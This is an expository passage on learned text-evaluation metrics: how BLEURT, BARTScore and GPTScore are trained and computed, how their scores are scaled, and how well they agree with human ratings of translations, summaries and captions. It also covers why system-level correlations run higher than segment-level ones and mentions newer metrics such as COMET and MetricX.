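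Every metric agreed less with the raters as the test set became more skewed, probably because good translations are hard to rank against each other. Skewing the training set affects only BLEURT, since BLEU and BERTScore are not trained on ratings. Without the artificial stage, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at a training skew of 1.0 and below sentence-level BLEU from 1.5 upwards. With the artificial stage, it fell below these baselines only at 3.0, the most extreme setting.

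The artificial stage clearly makes BLEURT more robust, but the training set shrinks as the skew grows, from 5,344 examples to about 1,090 at a skew of 1.5 and 640 at 3.0. Some of the collapse may therefore come from having too few ratings rather than from the skew itself.

### What the raters judged

BLEURT is trained to predict human ratings, so it can only learn what the raters were asked to judge. *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) describes the rating procedure. Each rater saw a reference translation and one machine translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how adequately the machine translation expressed the meaning of the reference. The rater did not see the source sentence or any competing translation. The organisers then standardised each score by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. A 90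 from someone who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes +1, and so does a 70 from someone who averages 50 with the same standard deviation.

For the 2017 test of single sentences, the organisers averaged 15 ratings per translation, which made the results almost completely repeatable. In 2018 they could not collect enough repeat ratings to do this (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018, *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task*), so the larger training sets of later years contain noisier ratings.

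This procedure measures how close an answer's meaning is to the reference's. That is closer to correctness than word overlap is, but the remaining difference matters for grading answers. A translation rater given the two answers to the hypothesis-test question should rate "Four" low, because it leaves out most of the reference's meaning. The seven-step answer conveys everything except the number, so the rater might well score it higher, and a BLEURT that predicted these ratings perfectly would then rank the wrong answer first. An answer could also lose points for adding a correct and useful detail that is not in the reference.

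Google Research, which publishes the software, says that BLEURT should in principle measure adequacy, but that raters' adequacy scores correlate strongly with fluency. The artificial training examples blur the distinction between the two further. BLEURT may therefore give a wrong answer a higher score because it is fluent, which is a concern now that language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

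### Moving to other kinds of text

Nearly all the ratings came from news. Sellam and Parikh put the collection at about 260,000 ratings and describe it as too limited for evaluating future systems. Oliva and colleagues point out that most metrics were first validated on one specific task. For a trained metric, the choice of task also determines what the metric learns.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested how much of the advantage remains when the subject changes. They collected about 25,000 expert judgements of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. Because correlations from different datasets are hard to compare, they measured each metric's lead over the average of three lexical metrics. Metrics trained on human ratings, including BLEURT, had a much smaller and sometimes negative lead on biomedical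 text than on the contest's usual material. BERTScore, which is not trained on ratings, showed no such gap.

They looked for the cause in COMET, which predicts human ratings much as BLEURT does but also takes the source sentence as input. Further training of the underlying language model improved BERTScore but not COMET, which suggests that the weakness comes from the training on ratings. Training on 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's Kendall correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and training on 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Even without these ratings, COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts, so training on ratings was still worthwhile. The study covers only one new domain, and its comparison assumes that lexical metrics work equally well in both domains. Answers to questions are further from the training data than biomedical translations are, and nothing in these results suggests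 that the loss would be smaller for them.

Sellam and colleagues had already found that BLEURT can adapt to a new task with few ratings. They tested it on 4,677 pairs from WebNLG, a contest in which systems turn database facts into short descriptions. Each pair was rated separately for semantics, grammar and fluency. BLEURT performed about as well as BERTScore before training on any of these ratings. A version trained on the artificial data but not the translation ratings became competitive after training on 836 examples. Plain BERT needed about a third of the data to beat the baselines on most of the tasks. Anyone with a few hundred answers labelled for correctness could try the same approach, using a tool included in the software. The model's input would still not include the question unless the user added it.

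### BLEURT-20 and its smaller versions

The original BLEURT works only in English. In *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020) extended it to other languages by training a multilingual BERT on the available ratings in all languages together. They left out the stage of training on artificial data because early multilingual experiments with it were inconclusive. The resulting models could often score languages they had seen no ratings for.

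Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, moved to RemBERT, a larger model with 32 layers and 579 million parameters, pretrained on 104 languages. This work led to BLEURT-20, the checkpoint (saved version of a trained model) that Google Research has recommended since October 2021. According to the software package's *BLEURT Checkpoints* page, BLEURT-20 was trained on about 430,000 human ratings from the 2015 to 2019 contests and about 160,000 artificial pairs. Some of the artificial pairs are "perfect", with a candidate identical to the reference, and others are "catastrophic", with a candidate made of random word pieces.

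These extremes, a copied reference and a string of random pieces, are much simpler than the original's 6.5 million altered sentences, and they teach the model little about a fluent sentence with one wrong number. The published recipe also does not include the middle stage with its six kinds of target. The ablation and the quality-drift experiment therefore apply to the original English BLEURT and are not direct evidence about BLEURT-20, even though many users call both "BLEURT".

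BLEURT-20 is slow without a graphics card, so the team also released smaller versions, made by *distillation*. A large "teacher" model scores unrated pairs, and a small "student" model learns to reproduce the scores. Pu and colleagues generated about 80 million of these pairs by altering Wikipedia sentences in 13 languages. The table shows how much agreement with human ratings the smaller versions lose, measured by a variant of Kendall's tau on single translations from the 2020 contest.

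| Version | Parameters (millions) | Agreement, into English | Agreement, from English | Minutes per 1,000 pairs, no graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 579 | 0.228 | 0.520 | 80.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D12 | 167 | 0.219 | 0.467 | 24.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D6 | 45 | 0.211 | 0.429 | 5.4 |
| BLEURT-20-D3 | 30 | 0.191 | 0.385 | 2.7 |

The 12-layer version keeps 96% of the full model's agreement with human ratings for English texts and about 90% for other languages. Pu and colleagues report 92.6% for other languages, but they used five separate student models, each specialised in a group of languages.

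### Scores from different checkpoints

Each checkpoint is a different model with its own scale. The early English checkpoints predict standardised ratings, so a score of 0 indicates a roughly average translation, and negative scores are normal. BLEURT-20's scores lie roughly between 0 for random output and 1 for a perfect match, though some fall outside that range.

Scores differ greatly even among the early checkpoints. The examples below come from versions converted to another software library, and all use the reference "hello world". The number after each checkpoint's name is the maximum input length in word pieces.

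| Checkpoint | "hi universe" | "bye world" |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 512 | −1.056 | −0.300 |
| Base, 128 | 0.360 | 0.072 |
| Base, 512 | 1.033 | 0.206 |
| Large, 128 | 0.002 | −0.665 |

Token F1 would score "bye world" above the paraphrase "hi universe", because only "bye world" shares a word with the reference. The base and large checkpoints score the paraphrase higher, and only the tiny one gets the order wrong. But a threshold of 0.5 would accept "hi universe" with the 512-piece base model from Sellam and colleagues and reject it with their large model, so a threshold is meaningless without the name of the checkpoint. If the user does not name one, the software loads a tiny test model that Google Research describes as very inaccurate.

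Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT applies one length limit to the reference and candidate together, and the software cuts off anything beyond it. The base checkpoint that Google Research used to recommend accepts 128 tokens, including three markers, which leaves 125 for the two texts. BLEURT-20 accepts 512. BERTScore with RoBERTa allows 510 for each text, so a long answer with a long reference reaches BLEURT's limit much sooner.

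Google Research also warns that BLEURT scores are noisy and recommends averaging them over many sentences to evaluate a system. This averaging does not make the score for a single answer more reliable.

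## BARTScore: the probability of generating one text from another

Unlike BLEURT, BARTScore needs no human ratings for training, because it uses a language model for something close to the model's usual task of producing text. Yuan and colleagues built it on BART, a *sequence-to-sequence* model whose encoder processes an input text and whose decoder produces an output text piece by piece. BART was pretrained to restore damaged texts. BERTScore uses only a model's embeddings, while BARTScore also uses the layer that predicts words.

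BARTScore measures how likely BART is to generate one text from another. It gives BART one text as input and, instead of letting it write freely, steps through the other text and records the probability BART gives to each next token.

An earlier metric, PRISM, also scored a text by the probability of generating it from another, but used a paraphrasing model trained from scratch. A paraphrasing model is suitable only when the two texts should mean the same thing, and a summary should contain less than its document. Starting from a general model such as BART avoids that restriction.

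### Sum or average?

Let $x$ be the input text and $y$ the text whose probability the model computes, with $m$ pieces. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\omega_t$ is the weight of piece $t$. Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring very common words, weighting by inverse document frequency, and weighting by each piece's prior probability. Nothing beat equal weights.

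Equal weights could mean 1 for each of the $m$ pieces, which gives a sum, or $1/m$, which gives an average. Suppose an answer has three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −2.77, and their mean is −0.92. If the same probabilities repeat over six pieces, the sum doubles to −5.55 and the mean stays at −0.92. A sum therefore penalises every additional piece, however predictable, and would heavily favour short answers.

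The released program, *bart_score.py*, averages. It divides the summed log probabilities by the length of the target text. Later papers mostly write the formula that way, including Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, who also print the log probability of each word in an example. The reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday." They start from a faulty translation and repair it step by step:

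| Candidate | BARTScore |
|---|---|
| Jerry went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday. | −3.81 |
| Mike went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday. | −2.85 |
| Mike went to the bookstore with friend Friday. | −1.89 |
| Mike went to the bookstore with my friend Thursday. | −1.24 |

The ten values for the last sentence (nine words and a full stop) add up to −14.83, which would give a mean of −1.48. The reported score is −1.24 because the program divides by 12, counting two invisible markers at the start and end of the text. Both markers must have been almost certain here, so they add almost nothing to the total. They hardly affect the score of a long text, but they supply two of the three values in the average for a one-piece answer.

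The example also shows how unevenly the metric penalises errors. The wrong name, "Jerry", has a log probability of −15.90, compared with −4.44 for "Mike", a difference of about 11.5. The penalty for the wrong day is only about 2.1, since "Friday" has −4.51 and "Thursday" has −2.42. The metric penalises leaving out "my" more than the wrong day, by about 3.7, because "friend" alone has −4.78 while "my" and "friend" together have −1.06. Yet the day matters far more than "my" to someone who asked when Mike goes to the bookstore, because it is the whole answer.

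A log probability has no lower limit, so in principle a single wrong word can lower BARTScore far more than it lowers BERTScore, where related words such as "four" and "seven" still have a high cosine similarity. But BARTScore averages the log probabilities of all the pieces, which reduces the effect of one wrong word in a longer answer. If eight pieces of a nine-piece answer each have a probability of 0.8 and the ninth, a wrong number, has 0.01, the mean log probability is −0.71, better than the −0.92 of the three-piece answer above.

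Lu and colleagues used the word-level scores to build a metric called BARTScore++. It finds the least probable word in the candidate, tries deleting it, replacing it or inserting a word, and keeps whichever edit raises BARTScore most. After several rounds, the total gain measures the obvious errors, and the remaining gap to the reference's score given itself measures smaller imperfections. The metric weights these two quantities separately. If both weights are 1, the repaired sentence's score cancels out, leaving ordinary BARTScore minus the reference's score given itself.

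### Four directions

Unlike BERTScore's F1, BARTScore changes if the candidate and the reference swap places, because generating a short text from a long one is a different task from the reverse. Yuan and colleagues define four versions of BARTScore and match them to different human judgements. In these versions, the source is the document that a system summarised or the sentence that it translated.

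| Input → text scored | Their name | Suited to judgements of |
|---|---|---|
| Source → candidate | Faithfulness | Factuality and relevance; also fluency and coherence |
| Reference → candidate | Precision | Whether the candidate's content is in the reference |
| Candidate → reference | Recall | How much of the reference's content the candidate covers |
| Average of the last two | F score | Informativeness and adequacy |

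BARTScore's F score is the plain average of precision and recall, whereas the F1 used in token overlap and BERTScore is their harmonic mean. Yuan and colleagues used the F score for their translation tests. For summaries, they used recall where raters had counted the reference's content units, and the source-to-candidate score for most other qualities.

The direction matters a great deal for short answers. With the earlier reference, "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test", recall should be very low for the candidate "Four", because BART has no basis for generating "hypothesis test" from it. The seven-step answer makes nearly every word of the reference except "Four" easy to generate, so recall would favour the wrong answer. Precision gives "Four" a better chance, because it is a likely first word. But the end marker comes next, which is improbable when the reference continues with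 "steps", and it weighs heavily in the score because the target has so few items.

*Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a paper on correcting false claims, computes the probability of the evidence given the corrected claim and interprets the result as how well the evidence supports the correction, although the two can differ. One correction reads "Exit the King is by Eugène Ionesco." The evidence adds that Ionesco wrote the play in French in 1962. The evidence fully supports the claim, but the score drops because "1962" can't be inferred from the claim. Computing the probability of the claim given the evidence would avoid this.

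The terms "precision" and "recall" are also used inconsistently. *add metrics*, an update to the code of the SCROLLS benchmark, uses "precision" for candidate-to-reference and "recall" for reference-to-candidate, while Yuan and colleagues do the reverse. This doesn't affect the average of the two, but anyone comparing precision or recall across papers has to check which text was the input.

When there are multiple references, the function for them in *bart_score.py* averages the scores by default, and the user has to ask for the maximum. Averaging makes little sense for questions with several acceptable answers, since a candidate that matches one of them perfectly would lose points for differing from the rest. The program accepts up to 1,024 pieces for each text, including markers, and cuts off the rest. This limit is higher than those of the other two metrics.

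### A question in place of the source

Source-to-candidate scoring needs no reference, so it can be used to score an answer with the question as the source. The score then means something different than it does for summarization, where the source contains the information that a good summary should repeat. A question usually lacks the information that a good answer should supply. Given "How many steps does a hypothesis test involve?", the probabilities BART assigns to "four" and "seven" can reflect only what it learned in training and which number is more common in such sentences. An answer that mostly repeats the question would probably score well.

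Evidence from conversation suggests that the problem is real. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) scored replies by their probability given the preceding dialogue, which, like a question, calls for a response rather than a restatement, and compared the scores with human ratings of qualities such as interest, relevance and fluency. The BARTScore version trained on news summaries had an average Spearman correlation of 0.06 across eight qualities for single replies, and an average of −0.09 for whole dialogues. Factual questions are a different task, and few of these qualities concern correctness, but the results give no reason to trust BART's probability of an answer given a question.

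When a system retrieves documents before answering, the retrieved text can serve as the source. The documentation of AutoRAG, a toolkit for evaluating such systems, recommends this for checking whether an answer follows the retrieved text. The task is then similar to summarisation, and a passage that gives the number of steps as four should make "seven" less probable. The score still doesn't measure whether the answer addresses the question, because a sentence copied from an irrelevant part of the passage would also be very probable.

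### Fine-tuning on summaries and paraphrases

Plain BART learned to restore damaged text, which differs from summarising or rewording it. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tested a publicly available BART that had been further trained to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. This version is the default in the released program. They created a third version by further training the summarising model on 30,000 examples from ParaBank2, a large collection of paraphrases. One pass through the examples took less than an hour on two graphics cards.

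Each kind of training changes which texts the model scores as probable. Paraphrase training improved agreement with ratings of translations, where the candidate and the reference should mean the same thing, but made the model worse at telling factual summaries from non-factual ones. On 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary, the version trained for summarisation scored the correct summary higher 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the version trained on paraphrases. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a summary is not a paraphrase of its document. The choice of version is less obvious for grading answers, because a full-sentence answer may be a paraphrase of a full-sentence reference, but a one-word answer is not.

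The fine-tuning may matter more than the choice of BART. On translations from seven languages into English, T5-base, a version of another sequence-to-sequence model, agreed with raters better than plain BART did for six of the languages. After both models were fine-tuned on the news summaries, BART was ahead for all seven, though sometimes by only 0.001.

### Prompts

A prompt here is a short phrase that tells the model what kind of text comes next. Yuan and colleagues started from "in summary" for scoring a candidate against its source and "in other words" for scoring it against a reference. They collected synonyms from a thesaurus website, which gave them 70 phrases of the first kind and 34 of the second, including "videlicet" and "not to beat about the bush". For summaries and for descriptions generated from data, they put every phrase in turn before the target text and averaged the resulting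 scores. With $n$ prompts, and $y^{(i)}$ for the target with the $i$-th prompt in front, the formula is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\log p(y^{(i)} \mid x)}{m_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of pieces in $y^{(i)}$, including the prompt, so the prompt's own log probabilities count toward the score. This can favor longer answers, because the prompt's total is averaged over more pieces. Suppose a prompt has four pieces with log probabilities that add up to −8. The three-piece answer from the earlier example now scores −1.54 and the six-piece answer −1.35, although they scored the same without the prompt.

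For translation, trying every phrase on every text would have taken too long, so the team searched for one good prompt on the 2018 contest data and chose "such as". Human ratings therefore had some influence on this variant. On German-to-English translations from 2019, the prompt raised the Kendall correlation from 0.205 to 0.238. For the other six language pairs, the correlation changed by at most 0.005 in either direction, so the German result looks like an exception.

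Yuan and colleagues also counted how many prompts improved agreement with each type of human judgement. Almost all of them helped with *semantic overlap*, meaning informativeness, relevance and coverage of the reference's content. Only a few helped with factuality, and the effect on fluency and coherence was unpredictable. The team did not test a cause, but a likely one is that the phrases usually introduce a restatement. After "in other words", a text that expresses the same content in new words becomes more probable, and raters of semantic overlap score such texts highly. The phrase gives no information about whether the number in the restatement should be four or seven, so a fluent restatement with the wrong number may benefit almost as much as a correct one. A phrase that introduces a summary also makes little difference to the model trained on summaries, because that model already gives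 summaries a high probability.

### Making the scores readable

BARTScore runs from minus infinity to 0, and a score of −1.24 can't be judged good or bad on its own. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of a piece, which is 0.29 for the repaired sentence about Mike. This probability is easier to picture but still indicates little about quality, because it also depends on how common and predictable the words are. In that sentence, "Mike" scores −4.44 even though it is correct, while "the" scores −0.71. An answer full of rare names can therefore score below one made of ordinary words even when both are right. Fluent wording also raises the score, and BART may favour text from related models for the same reason.

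Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, ran into this problem when they evaluated question-answering assistants for chip designers. They describe the raw scores as difficult to explain, and divide the score of the reference given itself by the score of the candidate. Writing $B(x \to y)$ for the BARTScore of $y$ given $x$, with $r$ the reference and $c$ the candidate, they use

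$$P = \frac{B(r \to r)}{B(r \to c)}, \qquad R = \frac{B(r \to r)}{B(c \to r)}.$$

If the reference scores −0.4 given itself and the candidate scores −1.0 given the reference, precision is −0.4 divided by −1.0, or 0.40. The ratio is positive because both scores are negative. Shi and colleagues average over four prompts, including "in other words", and then average precision and recall.

Shi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but the ratio exceeds 1 if a candidate is more probable than the reference itself, perhaps because the reference is clumsily worded. Unlike BERTScore's rescaling, the ratio can also change rankings, because the self-score differs between references. For example, two candidates with a raw precision score of −1.0 get 0.40 and 0.70 if their references score −0.4 and −0.7 given themselves. Candidates for the same question keep their order on precision, but the order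 across questions can change, and so can the correlation with human ratings. The normalisation may be an improvement, since it allows for references that are hard to generate, but Shi and colleagues did not compare the normalised scores with human ratings.

Eight models answered 100 questions written by engineers. Their answers had normalised BARTScores between 32% and 45% but BERTScores between 78% and 85%, because the two metrics use different scales.

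A different remedy is to score how much a probability changes. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, describes a metric called FFLM that rests on the intuition that consistent information should make a text more probable. The simplest version of such a change is

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

Suppose a rare name has a probability of 0.0001 without the document and 0.1 with it, while a common word has a probability of 0.1 in both cases. Given the document, both words have a log probability of −2.30. But the document raises the name's log probability by 6.91 and leaves the common word's unchanged, so only the name counts as evidence that the text draws on the document.

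### GPTScore

Fu and colleagues kept BARTScore's formula and changed the model and the input. Their metric, GPTScore, adds a description of the task and the quality being judged to the input. To score a summary's fluency, for example, it uses an instruction to write a fluent and grammatical summary of the text, then computes the probability that the model would continue with the candidate summary. They tested 19 models, from an 80-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on 37 datasets and 22 qualities. A user can switch from fluency to relevance by rewriting the instruction, with no new training.

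Instructions usually helped, though often only slightly. Averaged over the models, they raised the Spearman correlation with ratings of summary coherence from 0.380 to 0.402. More training on human feedback did not reliably help. On whole dialogues, the GPT-3 version text-davinci-001 averaged a correlation of 0.54, while text-davinci-003, which is the same size but tuned on human feedback, averaged 0.14. Fu and colleagues leave the reason open.

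One of the 22 qualities is correctness, but for dialogue it is defined as whether a reply is correct or misunderstood what came before, so it doesn't check an answer against the facts. GPTScore is also still a probability, so it too depends on how common and fluent the wording is. A language-model judge instead generates a verdict on the answer.

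## Validation on translation, summaries and captions

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 351 translation systems and 12 image-captioning systems. Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on translations and short descriptions of database facts, and Yuan and colleagues tested BARTScore on 16 datasets of translations, summaries and descriptions. All three teams also tested older metrics on the same texts, which people had already rated.

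The systems that produced the test translations, summaries and captions are all old. The translations come from the 2016 to 2019 editions of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and the captions from a 2015 contest. The newest summarisers in Yuan and colleagues' tests are models such as BART and T5. Current language models make fewer obvious errors, so the published correlations may overstate how well the metrics would rank their output.

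### Single translations

BERTScore's main test used 149 systems from the 2018 contest that translated between English and seven other languages. For German-to-English sentences, its Kendall correlation ($\tau$) with the raters was 0.550, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. If a metric puts a share $s$ of the translation pairs in the same order as the raters, then $\tau = 2s-1$. BERTScore ordered about 78% of the pairs correctly and BLEU about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERTScore beat BLEU in all 14 language directions, though it ordered only 63% of the pairs correctly from Chinese to English.

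WMT's official statistic leaves out pairs of translations with similar ratings, which are harder to rank. Sellam and colleagues included those pairs in an ordinary Kendall correlation for the German test, where BERTScore reached 0.422 and BLEU 0.316.

The table gives average correlations for single translations into English. The first four rows come from Sellam and colleagues, and the last comes from Yuan and colleagues, who also tested COMET, which predicts ratings from the source sentence as well as the reference.

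| Contest data | Statistic | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | BARTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ordinary Kendall | 0.324 | 0.580 | 0.625 | – | – |
| 2018 | Ordinary Kendall | 0.228 | 0.329 | 0.356 | – | – |
| 2019 | Ordinary Kendall | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.338 | – | – |
| 2019 | Official variant | 0.223 | 0.336 | 0.336 | – | – |
| 2019, second team | Official variant | 0.206 | 0.317 | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.339 |

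BLEURT's lead over BERTScore shrinks from 0.045 in 2017 to 0.018 in 2019, even though BLEURT had far more ratings to learn from by then. The 2019 lead amounts to less than one extra pair ordered correctly per hundred, and it disappears on the official statistic. The lead is small partly because BERTScore here runs on RoBERTa, while BLEURT builds on the older BERT. With BERT, BERTScore falls to 0.533 in 2017 and 0.300 in 2019, so training on ratings adds more than the table shows.

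The BARTScore figure is for its best version, which had both rounds of further training and used the prompt "such as". Plain BART reached 0.281, below BERTScore, and training on news summaries raised it to 0.317. Even so, it is impressive that BARTScore came within 0.002 of COMET without training on human ratings.

The last two rows also show how fragile such rankings are. Two teams ran BERTScore on the same contest data and got 0.336 and 0.317, a bigger gap than the one between most of the metrics. Much of the difference comes from Kazakh, where one team reports 0.431 and the other 0.351.

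### Captions

For captions, the choice between precision, recall and F1 mattered more than the choice of metric. Zhang and colleagues used BERTScore to score twelve entries to the 2015 COCO captioning contest, comparing each caption with about five human captions of the same image and keeping the highest score. They then compared the results with the share of each system's captions that people had judged at least as good as a human's. BERTScore's recall had a Pearson correlation of 0.888 with that share, F1 had 0.322 and precision had −0.105. BLEU had −0.019, and SPICE, a metric designed for captions, had 0.759.

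This is probably because a bland caption can score high on precision. Everything in "a man on a street" may match the human captions, even if they also mention the accident he is looking at. Recall penalises the omission. F1, the generally recommended score, was a poor metric for these captions, even though it used the same model and matching.

But with only twelve systems, these correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.888, and from −0.31 to 0.76 for 0.322. *BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021), a benchmark for comparing metrics across tasks, includes a larger test based on single captions. Recall did worse than precision on 5,664 rated captions from the Flickr8k dataset (0.411 against 0.482), but slightly better on 4,000 judgements from another caption dataset (0.535 against 0.496). Recall's advantage in the COCO test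 therefore doesn't hold for captions in general.

### Summaries and descriptions of data

Yuan and colleagues report that BARTScore was the best metric in 16 of 22 settings, where a setting is a dataset combined with a quality such as fluency or factuality. In eleven of these settings, BARTScore scored a summary against the source document without using a reference, and it was best in all eleven. The other eleven settings used references, which makes them more like grading an answer against a reference, and BARTScore was best in only five of them. In the one summarisation setting that used references, raters had counted how much of the reference's content each summary covered. ROUGE-1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.498 there, and the best BARTScore had 0.488.

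The count of 16 also uses whichever version of BARTScore did best in each setting. The default version, trained on news summaries, beats every rival in 12 settings, none of them in translation. Some of the largest margins come from a dataset of 60 news articles, each summarised by seven methods. On this dataset, BARTScore reached up to 0.701 for coherence, compared with 0.147 for BERTScore. Yuan and colleagues note that the seven methods differ enough in quality to be easy to tell apart.

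Of these results, those on factuality come closest to testing correctness, and they vary widely. BARTScore identified the correct one of two summaries of the same sentence 83.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for BERTScore and 83.9% for a human baseline. Its Pearson correlation with factuality ratings was 0.735 on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only 0.184 on 239 summaries from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries.

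One possible reason is that a BART model wrote the XSum summaries, and another BART model may also assign high probability to its false statements. But this can't be the whole explanation, since BERTScore reached only 0.024 on the same summaries, and QAGS, which was designed to check facts by generating questions and comparing the answers, reached 0.175. XSum summaries also reword their articles heavily, which makes a false statement harder to distinguish from a free paraphrase. The near-human result therefore applies to choosing between two versions of a sentence, and is only weak evidence that the metric can score the factuality of a single text.

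The BEAMetrics benchmark provides a comparison across tasks made by people who had not developed any of the three metrics, but it does not include BARTScore. The table shows Pearson correlations with ratings of correctness, using all available references. METEOR is a lexical metric that also matches word stems and synonyms.

| Task and dataset | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BERTScore F1 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
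| Translation, WMT 2019 | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.205 | 0.228 |
| Descriptions of data, WebNLG | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.621 | 0.684 |
| Simplification, ASSET | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 0.799 |
| Simplification in three languages, MUSS | 0.416 | 0.406 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Captions, Flickr8k | 0.487 | 0.565 | 0.474 | 0.606 |
| Captions, Pascal50S | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.526 | 0.573 |
| English summaries, REALSumm | 0.474 | 0.537 | 0.393 | 0.341 |
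| English summaries, SummEval | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Summaries in eight languages | 0.507 | 0.463 | 0.628 | 0.463 |

BLEURT does best on translation, the task it was trained on, and on both caption datasets, although its training included no captions. On English summaries, both learned metrics fall behind ROUGE and METEOR. Scialom and Hill suggest that tasks are harder for metrics when many different answers are acceptable and when judging them takes general knowledge. Unlike good translations, which must all say roughly the same thing, good summaries of a text can select different facts, and so can good answers to many questions. The benchmark's two short-answer question-answering datasets gave low correlations with human ratings.

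The WebNLG row is consistent with the transfer test by Sellam and colleagues, in which BLEURT handled WebNLG without further training. Nine systems had each described 223 sets of facts, and the researchers held out either some of the systems or some of the facts to see how well a trained metric scored unfamiliar ones. When the systems were new, plain BERT trained only on WebNLG ratings did worse than the older metrics on semantics, the closest of the three rated qualities to correctness.

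Using all the references usually raised correlation with human ratings. With only one, BERTScore's correlation on Flickr8k fell from 0.474 to 0.335. BLEURT was an exception on WebNLG, where its correlation was higher with one reference (0.771) than with all of them (0.684).

Small differences in such tables may be due to chance. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the rated data and recomputing the correlation each time. The confidence intervals were wide. Many metrics showed no statistically significant improvement over ROUGE, and BERTScore showed one only in some settings. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found wide intervals for correlations at the level of whole systems, and showed that larger samples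 narrow them considerably.

### Why correlations for whole systems are higher

Zhang and colleagues report that BERTScore's correlation with human ratings on German-to-English translations is 0.550 for individual segments and 0.999 for the average scores of the 16 systems. Besides the change from Kendall to Pearson correlation, three quantities explain most of the difference.

Let $\sigma_s$ be the spread of true quality between systems. Let $\sigma_b$ be the spread of the metric's consistent biases, such as always scoring one system's style too high. Let $\sigma_e$ be the size of its random error on a single sentence. If each system translates $n$ sentences, and the three are independent, the correlation between the metric's averages and the systems' true quality is

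$$r = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/n}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_s = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_e = 5$. With one sentence per system, $r$ is 0.20, because the random error is much larger than the other terms. With 3,000 sentences, about the size of a WMT test set, $r$ is 0.98. Averaging over more sentences reduces the random error but not the biases.

The formula also shows why agreement falls among the best systems. If the systems are so similar that $\sigma_s$ is 0.1 and nothing else changes, $r$ drops from 0.98 to 0.41, because the bias is now twice as large as the differences in quality.

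An outlier has the opposite effect because it widens the spread of scores. Suppose raters give four good systems 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives them 42, 40, 43 and 41. The Pearson correlation is 0. Adding a very poor fifth system, with 40 from the raters and 20 from the metric, raises it to 0.99, though the metric still can't rank the four good systems. The Kendall correlation rises less, from 0 to 0.4.

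Real contests show the same pattern. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that leading metrics in the 2019 contest reached system-level correlations as high as 0.9 across all systems but did much worse among the best few, with some negative correlations among the top four. This is weak evidence that a metric ranks those four backwards, because four normally distributed data points would give a negative correlation about one time in five even if the true correlation were 0.5. But the results do show that a metric's high correlation across a whole contest is a poor guide to how well it ranks the best systems.

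System-level correlations can be unstable, as they were for Turkish-to-English translation in 2018. With only five systems to compare, BERTScore's correlation was 0.054 for recall, 0.499 for F1 and 0.826 for F1 with idf weighting. At the segment level, the correlations for the same three versions were almost identical, between 0.290 and 0.296.

Because there were few real systems to compare, Zhang and colleagues created 10,000 artificial ones, each a random mixture of sentences from the real systems. On Czech-to-English translations, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings across these mixtures was 0.978. But when the team repeatedly drew 100 of them at random, BERTScore identified the one that people rated best only 17.5% of the time, compared with 13.4% for BLEU. That is far better than the 1% expected from guessing, but it shows that BERTScore usually missed the best system despite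 its high correlation.

Yuan and colleagues found that agreement with human raters on single sentences also fell when they kept only translations from the top systems. BARTScore's agreement fell less than that of the other metrics and stayed higher than all of theirs except COMET's. In BLEURT's quality-drift experiment, agreement likewise fell as the tested translations improved.

### COMET, MetricX and prompted language models

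The metrics that overtook BERTScore and BLEURT in translation mostly extend BLEURT's idea of learning from human ratings. COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, predicts a rating from sentence embeddings of the source, the candidate and the reference. MetricX is a family of larger models from Google. Its 2025 version adapts the language model Gemma 3 and learns from public WMT data, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues. It uses the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which has about twenty times as many parameters as BLEURT-20.

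For several years, these trained metrics led the WMT contests. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of translation into Ghanaian languages, notes that in 2022 learned metrics significantly outperformed BLEU, which ranked near the bottom in every scenario. By 2024, according to *REBEAL* (2026), newer metrics had superseded BERTScore too, although researchers still widely use it to compare systems.

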